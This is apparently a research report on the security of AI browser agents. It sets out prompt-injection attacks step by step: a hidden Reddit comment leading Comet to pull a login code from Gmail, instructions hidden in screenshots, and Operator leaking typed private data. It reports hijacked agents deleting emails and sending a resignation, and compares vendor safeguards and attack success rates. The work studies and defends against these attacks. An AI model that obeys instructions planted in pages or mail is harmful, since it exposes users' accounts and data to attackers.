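Comet may interrupt the user less than either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, contrasts ChatGPT agent's approval steps with Comet, which continued on its own once a task had started. According to the index's *Comet* entry, users could pause or stop it at any time, but the reviewers had not seen it ask for approval. It may still ask in some situations.

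### The same comparison with an email

If the user asks the agent to answer a message from their landlord, Operator again needs one sign-in and one handover, and a code sent to the user's phone might lengthen the handover. The user also has to stay on the page, because Operator's watch mode covers webmail. Operator then drafts the reply and asks before sending it. In Atlas, the mailbox is probably already open in a tab, so the task needs only one confirmation, with no sign-in or handover.

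The counts are the same as for the groceries, but skipping the login has more serious consequences with an inbox. An inbox is full of text from strangers, any of which might contain a prompt injection, whereas a grocery site mostly shows the agent product pages. In Atlas, the inbox is also in the same browser as every other account the user has open.

The day after ChatGPT Atlas launched, Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted the OpenAI security head's advice to use logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Stuckey considered adding ingredients to a shopping cart generally safer than a vague request to review emails and take whatever action they need. He recommended logged-out mode for anything that does not require an account.

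Willison liked logged-out mode but objected to leaving the choice to users, because he thinks it is unfair to expect them to make security decisions of this kind. The counts support his worry. Logged-out mode brings back the sign-in and the handover that the user's own browser had removed, so people have a reason to avoid it when a task needs an account. It adds no work on tasks that don't need one, such as comparing prices, and it keeps their accounts out of the agent's reach during those tasks.

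### Claude in Chrome becomes generally available

In summer 2026, Anthropic ended the test phase of its extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, and released it on every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). Anthropic aimed it particularly at internal dashboards, older business systems and supplier portals, which often have no connector but can be opened by an employee in a browser. The extension still did not run on phones or in other Chromium browsers.

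The release also changed how often users have to approve the agent's actions. In the pilot, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases, publishing and sharing personal data, and users could opt in to an experimental autonomous mode in which it asked less often. In November 2025, Anthropic added an option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out. Since the general release, Claude has by default approved the actions it judges safe. A separate classifier compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks any that do not match.

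This default applies in the new side panel, which Anthropic rolled out to Pro subscribers in stages and which Enterprise customers see only after an administrator turns it on. Users can switch back to manual approval or choose a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude acts without asking and without automatic checks.

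## What could attackers do to an agent that held a user's logins?

Sixteen days after Comet went on sale, the browser company Brave reported that a Reddit comment could make Comet's agent give away a login code from the user's mailbox. In other demonstrations, researchers got agents to leak emails, contact names and home addresses. None of the researchers identified a real victim, and a remote browser would have stopped only some of the attacks.

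### A page summary that opened a mailbox

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that starts when the user opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment hides instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The agent read the comment along with the rest of the page and followed the instructions:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
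2. It started a new login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It used a slightly altered form of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treats as a different site and so opens without the existing session.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

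The user did nothing after clicking the button. Comet had sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The same-origin policy did not help, because the agent opened Gmail itself. Comet also let the agent use every signed-in account for a task that needed none of them. Chaikin and Sahib's recommendations included that browsers separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing.

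Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published the details on 20 August. After further tests, Brave added that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack. PPC Land reported that Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the original demonstration but not close variants of it.

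### Instructions in a screenshot

Comet users can also take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model with the user's question. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss an attack like this.

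Brave reported the problem on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix. The attack works only if the user takes a screenshot of a page that contains it, which is less common than asking for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib write that the agent then misuses its browser tools, but their written description doesn't name any account the agent opened, so this is weaker evidence about logins than the Gmail case.

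In the same post, they report a flaw in Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. Asking its agent to go to a page was enough to send the page's text to the model, and visible instructions in that text could override what the user wanted.

### The audit before Comet's launch

Perplexity knew about this type of attack before it released Comet. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the auditors were already extracting email from Gmail in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, divides the product into two trust zones, areas that hold different data and need security controls on what passes between them. The user's machine holds the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers host the chat and agent sessions. The agent's tools for fetching pages, controlling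 the browser and searching the history all carry data between the two zones.

The auditors developed four techniques and built five working attacks from them. Each attack began with a user asking for a summary of a page the attacker controlled and ended with the user's emails on the attacker's server. Some pages imitated a security check, while others imitated messages from the system or the user. Most of the attacks sent the agent to an address on the attacker's site, which then redirected the browser to Gmail. Checking the address before the agent opened it would not have been enough, because the mailbox appeared only after the redirect.

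Trail of Bits says little about what Perplexity changed and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity later developed BrowseSafe, a system for detecting injections, which The Decoder covered.

Comet launched on 9 July, and by 25 July Brave had again used a page summary to get into Gmail. Perplexity may well have blocked the auditors' five attacks, but the agent could still open the mailbox while summarizing a page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond its measures against prompt injection.

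Brave found the first Comet flaw while comparing Comet with an agent it was building for its own browser, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's weaknesses. That is a good reason to be cautious about its broader claim that agentic browsing is "inherently dangerous", but its demonstration is easier to trust because auditors paid by Perplexity had reached the same mailbox in much the same way.

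### Other data, and other ways in

Other browsers had weaknesses similar to Comet's. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) covers several browsers, which it leaves unnamed because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. In one attack, a malicious page or attachment sent the agent to another service where the user was logged in. The browser supplied the user's cookies, and the agent passed on what it found there. The auditors also found that limits on where an agent could send data were usually easy to bypass.

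Another attack put instructions in an Instagram direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarize their messages, it followed those instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other conversations. Attackers could do the same through any service that shows its users text from strangers.

Some of the attacks changed things instead of stealing them. One page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. Other attacks filled the browsing history with pages the user hadn't chosen to visit, or planted false answers, such as the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

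An attacker may be able to steal a user's data without the browser's cookies. The security company LayerX found that a single crafted link could make Comet collect data from the email and calendar services a user had connected to it. According to PPC Land, LayerX reported this to Perplexity in late August 2025, and Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact". ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links, which can harm even a user who is not signed in to anything. Perplexity later reassessed that report and rated the flaw as more serious.

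### Early attacks on Atlas

Researchers began publishing attacks on Atlas within days of its release in October 2025. The browser's address bar accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) quotes a report by the security company NeuralTrust, which had disguised instructions as a web address. Atlas treated the text as the user's own request, which it trusts more than text on a web page. The attacker would presumably have to persuade the user to paste the false address into the bar.

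Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes a demonstration that one user posted on social media. Buttons on a page contained a hidden copy command, so when the agent clicked them, the command replaced the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. The user could then end up on a phishing site, but only if they later pasted the link.

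Rehberger, who had attacked Anthropic's computer use in 2024, told The Register that OpenAI's safeguards made Atlas harder to exploit. But he said in the same comments, which Futurism relayed, that carefully written web pages could still make Atlas repeat an attacker's text or use its tools. Tangermann reports in *Barred Out* that one researcher got Atlas to answer "Trust No AI".

None of these early reports describes theft of data from a logged-in account, so they are weaker evidence than the attacks on Comet. The experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which Atlas copied private data from one imitation site to another, is better evidence of what an attacker could take. OpenAI later built an automated attacker to look for such exploits.

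### The same theft from a remote browser

Rehberger had already stolen account data through Operator, whose browser ran on OpenAI's servers. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red that Willison (2025) linked to on 17 February, describes the attack. Rehberger put instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report about a software project, which strangers can usually file. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it opened an account page on a second site, where he was signed in. It then copied private details from that page and typed them into a third page.

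Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing. Rehberger's page sent each character to his server as the agent typed it, so the agent never had to press a button. The attack obtained a private email address from the forum Hacker News, and an address and phone number from Booking.com. His attempts to make Operator press "Update" buttons mostly failed because it asked first. Early on, however, it changed his GitHub status without asking.

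He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The attacks kept working for roughly two more weeks, then stopped. He could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

### Would a fresh remote browser have helped?

One way to judge these cases is to ask what would have happened if each victim had used a fresh remote browser and signed in there only to the accounts the task needed. Trail of Bits' January 2026 post gives some support for this approach. It recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, which would keep private data from logged-in sites out of the agent's context and protect the user's own sessions from changes. Trail of Bits concedes that this removes much of the convenience.

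The verdicts below are inferred from the published descriptions, not from new tests. If the user has signed in to an account remotely, an attack on that account counts as not prevented.

| Demonstration | What it reached or changed | Effect of a fresh remote browser | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, hidden Reddit comment | Email address and a login code in Gmail | Prevented | Both accounts would have asked for a login |
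| Comet, audit before launch | Emails in Gmail | Prevented | A page summary needs no mailbox login |
| Comet, text in a screenshot | The agent's browser tools | Reduced | The agent would still obey, but with fewer accounts in reach |
| Comet, crafted link | Connected email and calendar data | No difference | The data comes through connectors, not cookies |
| Comet, phishing links | The agent's answer | No difference | The attack needs no login |
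| Unnamed browsers, second site | Data from another logged-in service | Prevented | The browser would have no cookie for that service |
| Unnamed browsers, Instagram message | Contact names and message snippets | No difference | The user's task itself needs the Instagram login |
| Unnamed browsers, login link | A session in the attacker's account | Reduced | The user's own browser would keep its correct logins |
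| Unnamed browsers, false facts | The agent's answer | No difference | The attack needs no login |
| Atlas, disguised address | The agent's instructions | Reduced | The agent would still obey, but with fewer accounts in reach |
| Atlas, hidden copy command | The user's clipboard | Prevented | The agent would change the remote clipboard, unless the two are linked |
| Operator, GitHub issue | Email address, home address and phone number | No difference | The user had signed in remotely |

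In all three prevented account thefts, the attacker needed an account unrelated to the user's request. The remote browser would not have been signed in to those accounts unless the user had left them signed in after an earlier task. A remote browser therefore protects someone who mostly asks for summaries and price comparisons much better than someone who has the agent handle their email every day.

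The number of cases under each verdict means little because researchers chose what to attack, and because some harms, such as losing a mailbox, are far worse than others, such as getting a wrong answer about the moon.

An empty browser profile on the user's own device would also have stopped the three account thefts. Where the browser runs matters more for the clipboard and for attacks on the browser software. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches, so an attacker could lead a hijacked agent to a page that takes over the whole browser. A remote browser would keep that attack off the user's laptop.

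### What a demonstration can establish

A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on one version of a product, but not how often it would work on ordinary users. One of the audit's attacks on Comet worked only because the auditors had made spelling mistakes in it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Rehberger set off Operator's monitor during his tests, then waited a few days and tried again with refined attacks. His success also depended on how he worded the user's request.

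Researchers can make sure the test user is signed in to the right account and opens the right page. A real attacker has to wait for that to happen, but can leave the same attack text on a popular page and try it on everyone who visits with an agent. Even a low success rate could then produce many victims.

Repairs are also hard to judge. When an attack stops working, the vendor may have fixed the underlying vulnerability or may only have begun to detect that attack's wording. Comet's record between April and October 2025 suggests that Perplexity had not fixed the vulnerability.

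### Is there evidence of harm outside tests?

These researchers and two large studies of injections on real websites, the later from October 2026, document no case of a user losing money, data or an account through an attack on a browser agent. Perplexity reported no known data compromise from the flaw that Brave disclosed in August 2025, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, a summary on a news aggregator. Perplexity had an interest in saying so, but it was also better placed to notice a compromise than Gmail, where the attack would have looked like an ordinary visit from a signed-in user.

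This is fairly weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because a victim who lost an account might never connect the loss with a page they had asked an agent to summarise.

Lists of AI incidents can include vulnerabilities as well as actual harm, so counting every entry as a case of harm will overstate the number of victims. For example, OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) labels the Atlas address-bar flaw an "AI incident" because the vulnerability exists and attackers can exploit it.

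Researchers have, however, found many injections on real websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. In about four fifths of these cases, the site's own operator had added the text, often to protect content or detect bots. The ten most widespread templates include requests for random numbers or a story, but none for account data.

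Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models summarising pages. The models complied in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models given plain text had the highest rate. Both results probably understate the danger to someone with a logged-in agent, because a phrase search misses attacks in unusual wording and a public crawl does not include anyone's inbox or direct messages.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Perplexity and two universities, comes closer to real use. It started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models judged that 58,036 of the pages contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Some are probably false alarms, since one of the three models, GPT-5.5, wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean pages in a separate test. Even so, agents working for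 real users evidently encountered injections many times. The paper does not report whether any of them succeeded.

Most of the injections were probably not very dangerous as written. Chen and colleagues tested a sample, which included some older synthetic attacks, on seven models in a sandbox. The original text succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. They then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded on only 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5. These tests measured the models without the other safeguards a product might have, but they suggest that existing injections have a low success rate in large part because their writers have put little effort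 into them.

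## How did vendors limit agents that hold a user's logins?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Brave all tried to limit what a hijacked agent could do, but only Brave kept the agent away from the user's existing logins by default. Some limits are software rules that hold regardless of what the model has read. For example, if the browser gives the agent no download command, a prompt injection can't add one. Other limits depend on a model correctly judging that a page or action is suspicious, or on the user reading a confirmation prompt.

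### Atlas: fixed blocks, watch mode and logged-out mode

OpenAI barred Atlas's agent from running code in the browser, downloading files and installing extensions. The agent also could not access the computer's files or other apps. OpenAI doesn't explain how it enforces these limits, but a browser can enforce such limits by not giving the agent the commands it would need to break them. These limits would stop an attack like Rehberger's "Support Tool", which required the agent to download and launch a program.

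These blocks do little to protect online accounts, because sending an email or deleting a cloud document takes only ordinary clicks and typing. OpenAI demonstrated this with an attack that its automated attacker had found. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

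OpenAI kept Operator's watch mode, which required the user to keep the tab active on sites such as banks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. But software cannot tell whether anyone is reading the active tab.

Watch mode also starts only if the site is identified as sensitive. Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site the day after launch, and watch mode did not seem to start on either. The agent kept working while he used another application. This was one person's informal test, and OpenAI may have improved watch mode's coverage later.

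Logged-out mode is a stronger limit because software enforces it once the user selects it. If an injection sends the agent to Gmail, the agent reaches only a login page because it doesn't have the user's cookies. In the earlier example of ten signed-in accounts, a hijacked agent could not reach any of them at first. After the user approved a login at the shop, it could reach only that account. An attacker might still get the agent to ask for approval to sign in somewhere else. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) also mentions a setting that controls the agent's logins site by site.

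Removing cookies does not remove everything an attacker might use. In *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, Zenity Labs researchers planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory during an ordinary chat. Atlas could read the same memory, and the instruction affected its reply to a harmless question. The researchers did not report whether this also worked in logged-out mode.

According to Axios, OpenAI warned people using Atlas in agent mode that attackers might break its safeguards and act as them on sites where they were logged in. Two months after Atlas launched, OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It therefore also trained the model against newly found attacks and used monitors it could update quickly.

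### Claude in Chrome: sites, permissions and probes

Anthropic restricts which sites Claude can open. In the 2025 pilot, it blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission, but the other two categories remain blocked.

A blocklist protects only against the sites on it, and Anthropic says it has probably missed some. Companies can instead use an allowlist, which limits Claude to approved sites and so blocks any that nobody considered. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, Claude in Chrome is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

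On other sites, the user can either allow a single action or always allow actions on that site, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Even with the broader permission, Claude is supposed to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The rule on authorisations addresses the attack in Hossen's experiment, where agents approved a third party's access to the user's account.

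The guide also prohibits some actions even if the user permits them, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files. This is stricter than the pilot, in which Claude could make a purchase after asking. The guide does not explain which of these prohibitions are enforced by software. In "Skip all approvals" mode, some presumably depend on the model's training alone.

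One item on the list, following instructions from emails or web content, is prompt injection itself, which software can't simply block.

Anthropic uses probes to look for such instructions in the results of Claude's tool calls, including the pages it reads and the emails it opens. If a probe detects a likely attack, it adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion. According to Anthropic, Claude can then check with the user before acting. The content still reaches the model, so the probe helps only if it detects the attack and Claude follows the warning.

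### Claude's action classifier

The classifier that Anthropic added for the general release in 2026 uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons step by step before deciding whether to block it. This second stage clears many harmless actions that the filter flagged, but also a few dangerous ones.

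In Claude Code, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the content of files and web pages because it may include injected text. It also removes Claude's own explanations, so that a misled agent's reasoning can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. However, it can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as which of several jobs to cancel.

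The version in Chrome lacks some of this protection. According to Anthropic's safety page, the check has access to the latest screenshot. This probably helps the classifier predict what a click will do, since that depends on the page. But the screenshot may also contain an attacker's text, which the Claude Code version was designed to keep out.

The classifier can also be wrong about what the user agreed to. In Claude Code, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic reports that few or no test attacks got past the probes and classifier together. If the classifier keeps blocking Claude's actions, Claude goes back to asking the user to approve each step.

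### Chrome: the User Alignment Critic and Agent Origin Sets

Google also has a second model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, review the agent's actions. The main model, or planner, reads web pages and proposes an action. The Critic receives data about that action, without unfiltered page content, and rejects it if it does not serve the user's goal. The planner then has to try something else, and it can return control to the user after repeated rejections.

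The Critic therefore can't read instructions that an attacker writes on a page. An attacker who hijacks the planner might still influence the Critic through the actions the planner sends it for review. Brave, which uses a similar checker, warns that page content can shape the agent's output to attack the checker. Parker also acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planner. It might approve a click on a booking site without being able to check that the fare is the one the user wanted.

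Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can work during a task. The agent may read content from origins on a read-only list, and may also click and type on those on a read-writable list. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task without receiving untrusted page content. The browser can then withhold all other content from the model, including frames from unlisted origins embedded in listed pages. Software enforces the lists, but their contents depend partly on a model's judgement.

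Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google's first version of the design tracked only the read-writable list, but he did not explain how it handled sites that the agent only needed to read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents origin limits as one of three main protections for agentic browsing in Chrome but does not mention the read-only list.

### A train ticket with mail and bank tabs open

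Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to buy a train ticket. The user is signed in to the train company's site, and also to a mailbox and an online bank, which are open in other tabs not shared with the agent. The table below shows how the full design, with both lists, would apply. It is inferred from Parker's description, and the gating function's actual results could differ.

| Origin | List | Reason |
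|---|---|---|
| Train company's booking site | Read-writable | The agent has to choose a train and fill in the form |
| Timetable site | Read-only | The agent only needs to read the departure times |
| Advertisement in a frame on the booking page | Neither | It has nothing to do with the ticket |
| Mailbox | Neither | The task doesn't require email |
| Online bank | Neither | The user can pay by card without opening the bank's site |

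The user stays logged in to the mail and bank tabs, but the model can't read or click in them. A hijacked agent therefore starts with access to only one of the user's three accounts.

The train company might handle seat reservations through a partner on a different origin. When the planner proposes opening the partner's site, a variant of the Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the ticket. If it is, Chrome adds the origin and opens the page. Chrome makes the same check when a page redirects the browser, which matters because most of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet reached Gmail through a redirect.

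If the model writes a web address itself, a fixed software check allows only known, public addresses. The check is meant to stop the agent from sending out private data in the address.

An attacker might plant instructions in a traveller's review on the booking site, telling the agent to open the mailbox and copy a login code. If the planner follows them, the gating function has to check whether email is relevant to buying a train ticket. It should normally reject the mailbox, but it might treat an emailed code as part of the booking because companies do email codes to their customers. Chrome also keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as the bank's, and asks the user before the agent opens any of them.

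Once Chrome has admitted a site, the lists do not restrict what the agent does there. On the booking site, the injected instructions could still make the agent pick a more expensive fare, cancel another journey or post the user's home address in a public review. The Critic might reject the cancellation, because the user only asked to buy a ticket, but buying a more expensive fare looks like part of the task. The agent could also copy the home address from the booking account to the seat-reservation site, since both sites are now on the read-writable list.

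A broader request would expose more. If the user had also asked the agent to email the ticket to a friend, the mailbox would have been relevant too, and the origin lists don't distinguish between individual messages.

The confirmation before payment is the user's best chance to notice a wrong fare. Berschadski, writing for business customers, says Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker more cautiously says the agent "will try to pause". The difference matters because the software can request approval only for actions it identifies as high-stakes.

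### Brave: a separate profile

Brave creates a separate browser profile for its agent when the user turns on the feature, which Brave calls AI browsing. This profile does not share cookies, logins or caches with the user's main one.

This restores isolation inside a local browser. If a Reddit comment sends Brave's agent to Gmail, the request carries no Gmail cookie, even if the user is signed in to Gmail in another window. The agent reaches a login page, so an attack like the one on Comet fails. This protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the malicious comment or on the user answering a prompt.

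Brave's agent has its own profile, which makes it less convenient than an agent that shares the logins in the user's everyday browser. For example, it can't answer a landlord's email until the user signs in to the mailbox again in the agent's profile. Brave's help page mostly lists tasks that need no account, such as research, comparing prices, finding promotional codes and filling shopping carts.

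The isolation can also weaken over time, because the agent's profile keeps its data after the user closes the window. Logins can build up there, as they did in ChatGPT agent's remote browser. A separate profile also does not protect the user's device from attacks on the browser software.

Brave's software prevents the agent from opening the browser's settings, pages without an encrypted connection, the Chrome Web Store, or sites that the Safe Browsing service has flagged as dangerous. It also prevents the agent from deleting the logs of its own sessions.

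In May 2026 the feature was still an early test. Brave offered it in all its release channels, but only to people who turned on an experimental setting, so it is hard to know how many ordinary users would accept separate logins.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Brave warns users only about actions that its checker flags as risky, rather than asking for permission on each site. It argues that repeated prompts with little context train people to ignore them.

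Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence for this argument, though from programming rather than web browsing. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic tested users' attention in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful over time, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

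The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a long series of prompts is a weak safeguard.

People seem to pay more attention when they have one larger decision to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they had evidently considered them.

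Anthropic has moved away from asking users to approve a plan before Claude acts in Chrome. With manual approval on, Claude's older side panel lists the sites and the approach for the user to approve before Claude starts. The newer panel doesn't include this step. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

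### Zenity's objection and the vendors' answers

Zenity Labs objects that OpenAI left the choice between logged-in and logged-out mode to users who don't understand the risk. Atlas also saved the first choice as the default for later tasks. Someone who chose logged-in mode for one task would probably keep using it, even for tasks that needed no account.

Zenity Labs gave OpenAI credit for making users turn on agent mode themselves, whereas Comet let the model decide when to act. But Zenity Labs generally had little confidence in users' security decisions, and Willison had made much the same complaint earlier. Neither presented data on how many Atlas users chose each mode. The Claude Code study is only indirect evidence, because it tested how people respond to repeated prompts.

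OpenAI's approach was to "let users decide". In *Understanding prompt injections*, it says it explains the risks of certain features so that users can make informed choices. It also points to safeguards that don't depend on the user's choice, such as model training and monitors. These help in either mode, but they rely on models that can fail. This approach does not address the saved default. Atlas could have started every task logged out and asked for a login only when the task required one.

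Google and Anthropic ask less of the user during a task. Chrome's gating function selects the relevant sites, and Claude's classifier reviews each action. But both products still start with the user's existing logins. Anthropic recommends using Claude in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Brave sets up a similar profile automatically, while Claude's users have to create it themselves. Anthropic also tells them they remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser.

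## How often do attacks succeed, and what do the published figures show?

Anthropic appears to have published the most detailed figures on attacks against a browser agent. Its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, was 23.6% in August 2025 without safeguards and 0% in July 2026 with all safeguards on. Anthropic's defences improved between the two tests, but the company also changed the attacks, the grading and the way it counted, so the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI described its tests of Atlas without giving a success rate. In tests by outside researchers, attacks on one of Anthropic's models succeeded far more often than in Anthropic's own tests.

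### The pilot's 123 test cases

Before its 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a notice from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails. With the new safeguards on, it identified the message as probable phishing and did not delete the emails.

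Anthropic ran all these tests in the optional autonomous mode, so the default prompts might have stopped some of the attacks if users had read the prompts. Willison (2025) still called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate".

Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions hidden in form fields, web addresses or tab titles. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but five successes in 14 would produce 35.7%, so the set may have been small. Anthropic also designed some of the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the 0% result is less impressive than it would be against unfamiliar attacks.

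### The adaptive attacker of November 2025

Three months later, Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, and each figure below is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Safeguards from November |
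|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. The August safeguards had halved the attack success rate in the pilot's test, but reduced it by less than a quarter in this one. The 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 still means between 30 and 45 successful attacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

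### A retired test and a harder one

By the general release in summer 2026, the old test had become too easy. Anthropic reports that none of the test's attacks succeeded against the newer models Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, even without the probes or the action classifier. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without added safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5.

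Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the harder test with the best safeguards it had in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, hardly less than without safeguards. Against the earlier attacker, the November safeguards had reduced the rate for this model from 8.0% to 1.4%. As an estimate of the risk of using the product in November, 1.4% was too low, because better attacks already existed or soon would.

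With the 2026 probes and classifier both on, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low-severity. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may be due to chance, because Anthropic treats its agent-safety results for Mythos 5 as applying "by extension" to Fable 5.

### One model, many rates

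Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model in May, describes the harder test in more detail. The red-teamers built attacks for 129 simulated web environments, which Anthropic kept out of the models' training. Each model faced ten attempts per environment, and software inside the environment checked whether each attempt worked.

Anthropic ran the test with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The May safeguards reduced the rate to at most 0.5%. In July, Anthropic published further results for Opus 4.8 in auto mode, which combines probes with the action classifier.

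| Opus 4.8 configuration | Successful attempts | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, thinking | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| No safeguards, no thinking | 17.8% | 46.5% |
| May safeguards, thinking | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| May safeguards, no thinking | 0% | 0% |
| Auto mode, thinking | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Auto mode, no thinking | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A writer could therefore accurately quote Anthropic for almost any figure from 0% to 62.8% for the same model. Anthropic's help page for users gives the rate as "less than 0.08%", which matches one success in 1,290 attempts, but the page does not include the number of attempts.

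The help page also calls Opus 4.8 significantly more robust than previous models, while the system card describes it as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser test, where Opus 4.7 had an attack success rate of 40.0% with thinking enabled and no safeguards. But the test put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage because the red-teamers had developed their attacks against it and then reused them on the other models.

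### Why the figures do not form one curve

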